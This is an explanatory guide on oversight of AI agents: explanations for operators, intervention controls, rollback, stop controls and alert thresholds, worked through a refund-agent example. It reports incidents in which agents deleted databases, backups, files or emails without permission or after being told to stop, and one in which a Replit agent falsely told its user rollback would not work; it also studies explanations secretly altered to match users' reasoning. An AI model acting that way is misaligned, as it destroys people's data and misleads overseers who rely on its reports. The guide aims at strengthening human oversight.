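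Corrections can also concern the robot itself. A Fetch robot, which has an arm and a movable torso, has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives. Someone who thinks this is unnecessary might skip it and topple the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues show that one correction, that driving requires a tucked arm, is enough to justify the robot's plan.

How much an explanation can be shortened depends on the task. In computer tests with ten differences between the models, the smallest complete explanations contained two or three corrections for stacking blocks and one or two for a rover. In a logistics task with five differences, they contained four or five, so little could be left out. Finding the smallest explanation can also be too slow for a live display. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

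### Tests of model reconciliation with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, reports two studies that used maps of a damaged building. In the first, 22 people justified 12 plans by correcting a teammate's outdated map. With no limit on length, most people marked every difference between the maps. When asked to give as little information as possible, most marked the smallest set of differences that fully justified the plan. Many also added remarks, and some compared the costs of other routes, which suggests that not everyone found map corrections sufficient.

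In the second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's plan was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and five for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly, but the study did not compare them with people who judged the same plans without corrections. Participants had been told to expect a heavy penalty for accepting an unworkable plan, but every plan was workable. The study therefore shows that people can understand map corrections, but gives no evidence that corrections help them stop a dangerous plan.

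A robot can also avoid explaining itself by following the plan its operator expects. In the second study, such plans had an average cost of 16 units, almost three times the 5.5 of the robot's best plans, and people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The best plans needed 2.5 corrections on average. Plans in between cost 8.5 units and needed one correction.

### Choosing what to show and when

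Role is the easiest basis for tailoring, because the organisation already knows it. For the €140 refund, the shop could prepare these versions:

| Receiver | Decision | Time | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operator | Hold or release | Seven minutes | "Warehouse record shows one parcel but can be a day late. Courier's record shows both. Check that the parcel numbers match." |
| Experienced operator | Hold or release | Seven minutes | "Second parcel: courier's record only" |
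| Head of customer service | Extend a pause | A few minutes | "30 of the last 100 approvals relied on the courier's record, up from five" |
| Engineer | Find the cause | A morning | Full records of the 30 claims |

An operator's available time limits how much explanation they can use. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used simulated users to predict that people with little mental effort to spare would engage less with complex explanations, and a study with real users confirmed this. Operators may therefore leave detailed explanations unread when they are busiest.

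Timing matters too. Mueller and colleagues describe a study by Alam of a simulated diagnosis system, in which explanations affected people's trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Software may not detect these moments, so Mueller and colleagues suggest letting users ask for explanations.

Relying on operators to request explanations is risky, though, because people may not ask for more when the stakes are higher, as in the vehicle experiments. Chakraborti and colleagues also found that some people asked for explanations very often and others rarely. A sensible compromise is to show an explanation automatically when the system does something the operator probably doesn't expect and a mistake would have serious consequences, and to keep the rest one click away.

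The builder also has to choose between fixed layers and live adaptation. Fixed layers let every refund operator open the same short reason, then the evidence, then the full record. With live adaptation, software estimates what the operator knows and rewrites the explanation to match. Fixed layers are easier to test because there are only a few versions, and two operators discussing a claim can be sure they have seen the same thing.

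### Whether tailoring helps novices and experts

Details that help a beginner can burden an expert, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a paper on digital product advisors, uses this effect to predict that novices will find extra information more helpful than experts do. The prediction is about how people rate the advice, not whether they make better decisions.

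*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) found that novices and experts used an AI assistant differently while taking a test. Novices asked more questions and mainly used the assistant to learn, while experts used it to check their own answers. Experts were also more likely to notice and ignore false information from the assistant. An explanation that is easier for novices to follow will also make errors easier for them to accept, so it should include something they can check, like the parcel numbers above.

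*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested AI financial advice tailored in style and context. People with less investment experience moved further towards the AI's advice than experienced people did on every behavioural measure. The researchers found no reliable sign that either kind of tailoring worked differently for the two groups, although the experienced group was small and this analysis was exploratory. The experienced group nevertheless rated the AI higher on moral trust, so a builder can't use trust ratings to predict who is likely to follow bad advice.

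The main reason to give experts shorter explanations is to save them time. If an experienced refund operator uses the agent's reason only as a check, "Courier's record only" is enough. None of these results shows that experts catch more errors when software adapts explanations to them.

Evidence for tailoring to other traits is no stronger. *Explain it Like I'm Me* (Khadar, Timma and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings on demographics, personality and experience as mixed. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) points to need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, as a trait that can affect decisions. To tailor explanations to this trait, a shop would have to give its operators a personality test, which is hard to justify without evidence that the tailoring would help them stop more wrong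 payments.

Tests of adaptive explanations can also make errors unusually easy to correct. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), an agent gave directions, and its wrong suggestions were always the opposite of the correct direction. Participants knew this in advance, so anyone who suspected an error also knew which way to turn. A refund operator who distrusts an approval, however, still has to work out what the shop owes.

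### Explanations that match the operator's own criteria

The strongest evidence against tailoring comes from *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026). The researchers first had 167 people make decisions alone and estimated which criteria each person used. Participants then made 50 decisions with an AI's advice. The advice was always genuine, but the researchers secretly altered the explanations to resemble each participant's own reasoning.

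A number α set the strength of the change. At α = 0 the explanation used the AI's criteria, at α = 1 it used the participant's, and in between it used a weighted average of the two. Suppose that in predicting someone's income, the AI gives education a weight of 0.7 and working hours 0.3, while the participant gives them 0.2 and 0.8. At α = 0.75, the explanation gives education a weight of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.33, and working hours about 0.67. The participant reads that the AI relied mostly on working hours, when it relied mostly on education.

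The effects varied by task:

| Task | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Rose significantly at α of 0.75 or more |
| Would this person like a second date? | Rose even at α = 0.25 |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | No significant change |

In the reoffending task, participants' trust and satisfaction rose, but their decisions did not improve. A company that tested only satisfaction would have concluded that the false explanations were better. Yang and colleagues also found that matching made participants more uniformly susceptible, so a team of operators might be less likely to include someone who objects.

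A false reason does further damage when an operator receives it. Suppose the refund operator judges claims mainly by the customer's history, while the agent relies on a photograph. If the display emphasises the customer's six years of orders, the operator may release the payment without opening the photograph. They will also wrongly expect the agent to be strict with new customers.

Even if the AI is usually right, extra agreement with it is worthwhile at the shop's costs only if it prevents more than ten mistaken holds for every wrong payment it lets through. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations can raise agreement without raising accuracy.

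Zhou and Danks have a better argument for allowing some inaccuracy, which is that a false simplification can help people if it is wrong only about situations they never face. "The agent pays only when the warehouse has both parcels" might be good enough for a customer, but it is dangerous for an operator, whose job is to handle the exceptions.

A designer might also distort explanations to steer people away from the AI's errors. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) re-examined an experiment of this kind on stock trading and found that reactions varied, with some people distrusting the AI and wrongly going against its suggestions. A system that can tell when its answer is doubtful could show the operator why instead of distorting the explanation.

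As a basic safeguard, tailoring should change only the length, order and wording of an explanation, never the reasons. Model reconciliation includes this rule, and Chakraborti and colleagues warn that without it a planner could give explanations that are false according to its own model. Builders can check for violations by generating explanations of the same decision for several operator profiles and comparing the reasons in each with the agent's records.

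True facts can still mislead if the system selects the most agreeable ones. A decision may have several equally small explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value them differently. For oversight, the builder should prefer facts the operator can verify and always include the strongest evidence against the decision.

Yang and colleagues call for verification and disclosure. When they told participants about the adjustment, 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary in high-stakes cases, and 71.8% disagreed with making the adjustment in those cases. This shows that people want disclosure, but not that it protects them. A label such as "Shortened for experienced operators", with the full version beside it, is therefore worth having, but it can't make a false reason acceptable.

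### When the system is wrong about the operator

A truthful explanation still fails if it doesn't answer the question its recipient has. Suppose the search robot's operator was on the phone when the message about corridor 1 appeared. The system treats that message as read and now sends only "Corridor 2 is blocked." The operator still doesn't know why the robot is taking a route 50 seconds slower than corridor 1. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the system already had the person's model of the situation, and acknowledged that in practice it would have to learn that model.

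It is difficult to infer a person's expertise from their behaviour. In the test-taking study, novices' questions were longer than experts', contained more jargon and seemed more expert. Software that judged expertise by these questions could have given novices, who needed the most help, short answers full of technical terms. *ExPerT* (2026) tries to resolve such ambiguities by combining the text of a question with the user's typing patterns. But an operator might also type differently because they are tired or have a new keyboard, so builders should test such estimates in the workplace.

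Showing an expert too much usually costs less than showing a novice too little. If an extra line takes five seconds to read, the refund operator spends five minutes a day reading it across 60 claims. Even among two-parcel claims, where 16% of payments are wrong, a seven-minute check saves an average of €9.60, so those five minutes are worth at most about €7. Leaving the line out saves money only if the operator, without it, misses an extra wrong payment less often than about once every nine days.

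The builder can start with facts the shop already has, such as what the operator covered in onboarding, and let operators correct their own profiles. If it is unclear whether an operator knows about corridor 1, the system should mention both corridors. News of an update should go to everyone, because experienced operators have old habits to unlearn.

Operators can also ask about the alternative they have in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a person's question into a constraint on the planner. If the operator asks "Why not corridor 2?", the software looks for a plan that uses corridor 2 and reports that none works. The software doesn't need to estimate what the operator believes, but this approach helps only if the operator already suspects something.

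The shop's logs will show some of the remaining mistakes. If experienced operators keep opening the full version for one type of claim, the short version is leaving out something they need.

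## Give the operator ways to stop, correct and undo

Forecasts and explanations help only if the operator can act on them. The refund operator can hold a payment before 18:00, but that won't solve every problem, so the builder has to decide which other controls to provide.

### Six levels of intervention

Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, define an intervention as a user's action that makes a running automated system depart from its preset behaviour. Interventions deal with exceptions that the designers did not foresee. They take effect immediately, and afterwards the system carries on as before. By contrast, an emergency stop shuts the system down, and restarting it is often awkward, while a reconfiguration changes the system permanently.

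*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) sorts interventions into six levels. The car and home examples below are Herrmann's. The refund examples are invented and involve a courier who has been recording parcels as returned when they were not.

| Level | What the operator does | Car or home | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects a result for now | Stops automatic parking until some children have passed | Holds one payment until the warehouse confirms the return |
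| 2 | Takes over or changes the decision | Parks by hand to keep off the soil around a tree | Changes €140 to €70 |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for this case | Makes the car turn further away from the tree | Has the agent decide again without the courier's record |
| 4 | Tries a change to see what happens | Raises the threshold of a heating alarm as a test | Reruns the morning's approvals without the courier's records |
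| 5 | Changes the rules for a future period or type of case | Reduces the garden watering for several days | Reviews all claims from this courier by hand until Friday |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delays several appliances until the sun is out | Also stops the stock system from reselling the "returned" goods |

The levels are ordered by how much mental effort they take, especially planning. Someone who pauses a system only has to decide when to resume, while someone who changes a rule for next week has to predict its effects. Herrmann derived this order from a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their actions, and has not tested it on users. The order also doesn't reflect cost, since pausing the refund agent takes almost no thought, but moving an hour's claims to the next day costs €600.

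### A pump and a courier

In Herrmann's example of a physical system, software monitors a pump and warns that its pressure is fluctuating too much. The plant operator suspects a false alarm. She can ignore the warning for now, with a spare pump ready, and see whether the prediction was right. She can also raise the amount of fluctuation the software tolerates. Before relying on the new threshold, she can look up old cases in which the software correctly predicted a failure and check whether it would still have warned her.

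Suppose the records contain 40 warnings, of which ten were correct. The new threshold would have removed 24 of the 30 false alarms and one of the correct warnings. If a needless replacement costs €2,000 and an unexpected failure costs €30,000, the change would have saved €48,000 and cost €30,000, a net saving of €18,000. Missing a second failure would have turned that into a loss, so ten failures are too few to show whether the new threshold saves money. The test is still useful because it cost nothing and showed the operator to watch for missed failures.

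At the refund shop, the operator finds one payment for a parcel that never arrived, and holds it. The operator then reruns the 30 approvals that relied on the courier's records, leaving those records out, to see how far the problem goes. The test changes no payments. The agent refuses 12 of the 30 claims, so the operator holds those 12 payments and spends 84 minutes checking them. Later claims involving this courier go to manual review until Friday. The operator then discovers that the stock system puts an item back on sale whenever the agent approves a refund, so the shop may be selling goods it doesn't have.

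With only a pause button, the operator would have had to stop 100 claims an hour to deal with a fault in fewer than a third of them.

### What an intervention interface needs

Schmidt and Herrmann adapted their design principles from well-known rules for ordinary software, and Herrmann expanded them into requirements. For the refund shop, the main ones would be:

- The screen always shows whether the agent or the operator is in control of a claim, and when this will change. Colleagues who deal with the same claim can see it too.
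- The operator can start and end an intervention with one or two clicks.
- The operator can reverse both the agent's actions and their own, without having to remember the earlier settings.
- The operator can preview the effect of a change before it applies to real payments.
- The system records every intervention, with the operator's reason.

It can be hard to tell who is in control. Schmidt and Herrmann imagine someone in an automated car who presses the accelerator and then lifts their foot. The person may want to slow down, or may want the car to set its own speed again. The designer has to pick one meaning and make it clear to the person in the car.

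Operators can also forget to return control. Some trucks have an assistant that brakes automatically to prevent collisions. It may brake unnecessarily when cars cut in from a slip road, so some drivers switch it off. They sometimes forget to switch it back on, which has led to accidents. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which the assistant switches itself back on and tells the driver.

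A timer suits the braking assistant because the truck is safer with the assistant on. But if the refund operator pauses the agent because it is misreading claims, an automatic restart after an hour will bring the errors back. Herrmann allows an intervention to end after either an event or a set time, so the pause could last until someone confirms the repair. Or the agent could restart after an hour with all its new payments on hold. The builder should default to the state that does less harm if everyone forgets about the intervention.

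Repeated interventions suggest that the system needs a permanent change. Herrmann compares this to an office coffee machine that lets a person add water for one cup without changing the next person's coffee. If almost everyone adds water, someone should change the standard setting. The refund screen could offer "this claim only", "until Friday" and "propose a permanent change", and send the proposals to the engineers for approval.

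These requirements come from reasoning and examples. Herrmann notes that no empirical studies have derived such requirements and nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface to test. Laboratory studies are also difficult because interventions deal with rare problems that researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce.

### Editing plans and taking over from an AI agent

Some agent interfaces already have several of these controls. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Microsoft prototype for agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The agent first shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes in a message, and the agent begins only when the user accepts the plan. If it needs a new plan later, it must ask for approval again.

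For the customer who wrote "close this", the refund operator could delete the step "Delete the customer's account" and accept the rest.

While the agent works, the user can pause it, change the remaining steps or take over the built-in web browser. During a takeover, the interface displays a notice that the user is in control and should tell the agent about any changes they make. Otherwise, the agent might act on an outdated view of the page. For example, if the user had corrected a refund from €140 to €70 by hand, the agent might enter €140 again.

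Magentic-UI also has an action guard, which checks every action before it runs. The developer gives each type of action one of three labels:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The guard asks the user for approval.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling. The action runs immediately.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model decides whether to ask the user.

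Many of the difficult cases fall under "maybe". *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A typed command usually has more direct power over files and networks, but is often easier to audit.

Suppose an agent makes 200 clicks an hour, five of them irreversible, and the language model flags 98% of the irreversible ones for approval. About one irreversible click will go through unapproved in every ten-hour day. Asking the operator about every click would prevent this but produce far more requests than a person could examine. The builder can reduce the risk by removing powers the agent doesn't need. Magentic-UI, for instance, lets users list the websites an agent may visit, and runs the agent's browser and code in isolated containers.

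### Forking a run from an earlier step

Operators often notice an error only after the system has taken several more steps. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents about this problem. If the users let the agent continue, the error could spread, but if they restarted it, they lost the sound work too.

VibeTrace draws the agent's trace as a diagram of linked steps. Users can select an earlier step and write a correction, and the agent continues from there on a new branch. The old branch stays visible for comparison. Users can also comment on steps or give feedback on the final result.

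One participant asked for a web application that suggests meals. The agent built it in a style he didn't want, without asking him. He went back to the point just before the agent started building, which kept the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to settle the design first. On the new branch, the agent asked him several questions about the design, and the result suited him better.

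VibeTrace then turned his correction into a general instruction to ask about design before building, and the agent followed it in a later project. This is convenient, but it makes a one-off correction permanent. A refund operator who tells the agent to ignore a courier's record during a bad week would not want that to become a standing rule. VibeTrace shows where each learned instruction came from, but a shop should also require someone to approve each one.

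There is little evidence yet that forking improves results. In a benchmark test, Yan and colleagues replaced the human feedback with automatic hints. The instructions learned from these hints raised the agent's success rate on 20 new programming tasks from 65% to 68%, a gain of less than one task per run. A study with 20 people tested how well they could read the diagrams but did not ask them to intervene.

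A fork also can't undo what the agent has already done outside the run. If the agent emailed a customer from the abandoned branch, the customer still has the email.

### Staged execution, checkpoints and rollback

With staged execution, the agent prepares its changes where they have no effect yet, and a separate step applies them. The refund agent already works this way, because its approvals wait in a queue until the 18:00 payment run. A coding agent can edit a copy of a database and leave the live one unchanged until a person has checked the result.

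A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state, and rollback means returning to it. Suppose the shop saves its refund database every hour, and at 11:40 the operator finds that the agent has damaged some records. Restoring the 11:00 copy removes the damage, but it also erases the work done on about 67 claims, nearly all of it sound. Reversing only the actions on the damaged claims would be better. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's report on AI agents describes a Google Cloud proposal for this, the undo stack, which groups an agent's actions into chunks that someone can reverse as a unit. For a refund, one chunk might contain the approval, the change in stock and the draft message to the customer.

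Checkpoints don't help if the agent can delete them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with a single request to the company's cloud provider, causing a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the provider's software didn't ask for confirmation. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, according to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. No operator could have noticed and stopped the deletion within nine seconds, so the protection had to be in place beforehand.

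A law professor had better luck in November 2026, after Anthropic's Claude, asked to renumber pages, deleted an entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the notes' recovery to Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

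Operators also need to know that recovery is possible. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive then announced a separation between development and live databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

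An operator who had believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there. The interface should therefore get the recovery options directly from the backup system and show them beside the damaged records, for example "Last copy 11:00, restore tested on Monday".

### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions have no rollback. A customer may already have read an email, a stranger may have copied a leaked password, and a robot arm may have hit someone. For each such action, the builder can try these measures, roughly in this order:

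1. Replace the action with a reversible one. The agent can move files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, or close a customer's account without deleting it.
2. Add a delay. An email can wait ten minutes in an outbox, provided that the operator can see it there.
3. Limit the damage. The agent can change five records and wait for a check before it changes 5,000.
4. Require a person's approval, or don't let the agent perform the action at all.
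5. Prepare a remedy, such as a correction to the customer or a new password.

A payment can only sometimes be reversed. Suppose the bank can recall 90% of the payments that the operator flags in the evening, after the 18:00 run. If the operator flags the eight wrong two-parcel payments, the shop gets back 7.2 of them on average, or €432. Holding all eight before 18:00 would have saved €480. Nobody flagged the other 12 wrong payments, so that money stays lost and the shop recovers only 36% of the day's losses.

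The recall option also changes when the operator should hold a payment. Suppose a payment has probability p of being wrong, and the warehouse's evening record will show for certain whether it is. If the shop releases the payment and recalls it when necessary, the average loss is 0.1 × €60 × p, or €6p. Holding it costs €6(1 − p) on average. Holding is cheaper only when p is above 50%, compared with 9% without the recall option. With a reliable way to undo mistakes, the operator can release more doubtful payments on time.

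This depends on finding the errors. If the shop finds only half of them in the evening record, it loses the undetected half and a tenth of the rest, or €33p on average. The threshold falls to 6/39, or about 15%. A builder who adds an undo button should also work out how operators will learn that they need it.

### A stop control outside the agent's reach

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, told the AI agent OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her inbox, but it started deleting emails without asking. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she had to run to the computer hosting it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had repeatedly told the agent to stop. By her account, it had lost her original instruction during context compaction, which shortens a long conversation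 so the model can continue.

The model has to interpret a stop request sent as a message, so it may misinterpret the request, fail to act on it or process it only after the next action. Ending the program on the host computer doesn't depend on the model, but Yue could do this only at that computer. Operators need a stop control that doesn't depend on the model and works from wherever they supervise the agent.

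This is the main idea of the interruptibility principle in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. People should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. The Singapore AI Safety Institute divides the work as follows:

- Developers build the stop and override controls outside the agent's reasoning process, along with ways to redirect the agent without ending the whole task.
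- The organisation that uses the agent decides what should trigger an intervention.
- Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs has to reverse its effects when necessary.

If the refund agent runs on a cloud provider's computers and changes the shop's database, the contract should specify who must restore what, which is easy to overlook.

Stopping everything is often excessive, so the companion report also describes IBM's "containment ladder", which matches the response to the severity of the problem. The operator might first slow the refund agent from 100 claims an hour to 20, then remove its power to approve payments, and finally shut it down. Huawei's rules for agents on its operating system forbid them to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a program, because this would trap the user.

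A stop can also cause harm if it comes halfway through a task. For example, the agent may have approved a refund but not yet recorded the returned goods. An ordinary pause can wait until the agent finishes its current chunk of actions, while an emergency stop takes effect at once and lists the unfinished work. Builders should test both on a busy agent, since an idle one will nearly always stop cleanly.

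### What operators can borrow from algorithmic recourse

Researchers usually treat algorithmic recourse, which is meant for people affected by a decision, as an optimisation problem. Let x be the facts about a person, f the system that decides, and c(x, x′) the burden on the person of changing x to x′. The software looks for the x′ with the lowest c(x, x′) among those that are feasible and for which f(x′) is the result the person wants.

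Suppose a lender calculates a score as half of a person's income minus their debt, both in thousands of euros, and approves loans at a score of 10. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 scores 7. She could reach 10 by paying off €3,000 or earning €6,000 more. If paying off €1,000 takes her one unit of effort and earning an extra €1,000 takes two, these options take 3 and 12 units, so the software recommends paying off €3,000. If she can pay off only €2,000, she also needs to earn €2,000 more, for a total of 6 units. The feasibility condition rules out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. The advice assumes that the lender will still use the same formula when she reapplies.

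Operators can use the same kind of what-if query for a different purpose. The refund operator can use it to find the fact worth checking, or can keep the facts the same and ask what result a different rule would have produced. They should not change the facts of a claim to get a better result, because that would falsify the record.

For example, the shop requires photographs for claims above €200. The operator asks what would have happened yesterday if the limit had been €120. The software finds that the change would have stopped three wrong payments, saving €180, but delayed 70 correct ones, costing €420, so the operator keeps the €200 limit. Unlike an applicant's tool, which needs to consider only one person's case, an operator's tool should always show how a change affects other cases.

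In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that the focus of recourse explanations on feasible, actionable advice has conceptual pitfalls and can lead to "explanation hacking", which undermines the ethical case for giving such explanations. They think explanations should aim at understanding. The loan example shows how the problem might arise. Several pieces of advice are true, and a lender could pick the one that suits its own business, such as advice that leads the applicant to buy another of its products. She would learn how to get a loan without learning whether the formula is fair.

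Someone who needs a loan next month may still prefer practical advice to an explanation of the formula, and a lender could provide both. The criticism applies more strongly to operators, because their job includes judging whether the rule is right. "The agent would refuse this claim if the photograph were in another file format" is a correct answer to a what-if query, and an operator could use it to get the claim refused. But the operator should instead report a fault, since the file format has nothing to do with what the shop owes.

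### Grounds to object and authority to act

Contesting a decision means objecting to it and having someone reconsider it. An override corrects one result, while an objection can also challenge the rule or evidence behind it. An operator needs grounds to object, which at the refund shop are the rule the agent applied, the records it used and the strongest evidence against its decision. An operator who sees only "Approved, 97% confidence" may feel uneasy about the decision but has no grounds to object.

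Operators also need the authority to intervene when they have grounds to do so. Herrmann argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI's result only if their organisation protects or even encourages such decisions. Managers should make clear who may intervene and under what conditions, and should discuss interventions with the team afterwards. Herrmann also suggests that employees consider what they would decide before looking at the AI's proposal, which makes them more likely to question it.

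Operators may object to things they don't have the authority to change. If the refund operator thinks a rule is wrong, the objection might go to the head of customer service. The head would have a deadline to answer, and the affected payments would stay on hold until then. The operator and others who depend on the decision should hear the outcome. In Herrmann's example, when a homeowner overrides a burglar alarm, the security company needs to be able to verify that the resident did it.

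Managers can take this authority away in practice by how they judge interventions. Suppose the bank cannot recall payments, and a two-parcel payment is still unexamined at 17:55. Its 16% chance of being wrong is above the 9% threshold, so the operator should hold it. But about five out of six such holds will delay a correct payment. If the manager counts each of those holds as a mistake, the operator will soon learn to release such payments.

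## Set alerts and approval requests at a rate people can handle

The refund operator can stop a wrong payment only after noticing it. The operator has time to examine 60 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day, so the builder has to decide how suspicious a payment must look before the software raises an alert. Agents that stop to ask for permission pose the same problem, because every request takes some of the operator's attention.

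### Why most alerts are false

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, sorts the results of monitoring into four kinds:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | Hit | Miss |
| Correct payment | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of wrong payments that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct payments that do. Suppose the refund alert has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 16 of the day's 20 wrong payments and 98 of the 980 correct ones, so the operator gets 114 alerts. Only 14% of them point to wrong payments.

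This happens because errors are rare. Correct payments outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of the correct ones is still a large number. The general rule is:

odds that an alert is true = (wrong payments ÷ correct payments) × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the odds that an alert is true are 1/49 × 8, or about one true alert for every six false ones. For half of the alerts to be true, the hit rate would have to be 49 times the false-alarm rate, so an alert that catches 80% of errors could flag only 1.6% of correct payments. This is harder to achieve when the agent makes fewer errors. If it made ten errors a day instead of 20, only 7.5% of alerts would be true at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

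### The refund alert from start to finish

The operator has time for only 60 of the 114 alerts. If they open 60 at random, they see about 8.4 of the 16 flagged errors. Suppose the builder raises the threshold, so that the alert flags 60% of wrong payments and 3% of correct ones. That gives 12 true alerts and about 29 false ones. The operator can examine all 41, so they see 12 errors instead of about 8.4, even though the system flags fewer errors in total.

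Both settings could come from the same detector with different alert thresholds, because d′ is about 2.1 for each. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a detector separates two groups. It is the distance between their average scores in standard deviations, assuming that both groups' scores form bell curves of the same width. Lowering the threshold again would add about 73 alerts and catch four more errors. That is an error rate of 5.5% among the added alerts, below the 9% cutoff for holding a payment.

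The best threshold for this detector produces just as many alerts as the operator can review in a day. At a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, the detector would catch about 67% of errors and produce 59 alerts. If all the payments wait until 18:00, the builder can get nearly the same result by ranking them and letting the operator work down from the most suspicious. A fixed threshold is necessary when the operator has to respond as payments come in.

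Suppose the shop now pays refunds as soon as the agent approves them, so the operator has to recall wrong payments instead of holding them. With the stricter alert, the operator examines 12 wrong payments a day and recognises 70% of them, or 8.4. The bank recalls 90% of those, so the shop reverses about 7.6 of its 20 daily errors and saves about €454 a day.

By comparison, 60 randomly chosen claims contain 1.2 errors on average, and checking them prevents about 0.8. The 50 two-parcel claims contain eight errors, and checking them prevents about five. This simple rule from the map of the agent's weak spots is therefore two-thirds as effective as the alert, and the shop should have it working before it pays for a detector.

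The same sum shows which part of the process is worth improving:

| Step | Success rate now | Errors prevented if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| The alert flags the wrong payment | 60% | 12.6 |
| The operator recognises the error | 70% | 10.8 |
| The bank recalls the payment | 90% | 8.4 |

Perfect recalls would save at most another €50 a day. Detection has the most room for improvement, but improving it requires new evidence, such as the courier's records, because lowering the threshold would produce more alerts than the operator can read. Recognition may be the cheapest step to improve. If showing the warehouse record beside each alert raised recognition from 70% to 85%, the shop would prevent about 9.2 errors a day.

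### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals have had this problem with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US company that makes hospital records software, built a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a hit rate of 33%. It also flagged 17% of the stays without sepsis, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

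A doctor who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that a doctor who responded every time the model's score passed the threshold would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

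The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Epic replied that the study had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. That is true, but the model missed two-thirds of cases even at that threshold, and it would have missed more at a higher one.

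Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUROC rose to between 0.82 and 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. Most alerts were still false, because sepsis is rare. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

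The share of true alerts also depends on whether one counts by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues applied an untuned copy of the second version to 31,951 hospital stays in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). They found six false alerts for every true one when counting by patient, and 24 when counting by prediction, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift.

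Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after a false alarm. In this study, an eight-hour mute reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. Tuttle and colleagues think the mutes triggered by early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come as the patient deteriorated. If the refund shop muted alerts about a courier for a day after one false alarm, it could miss a real fault in that courier's records.

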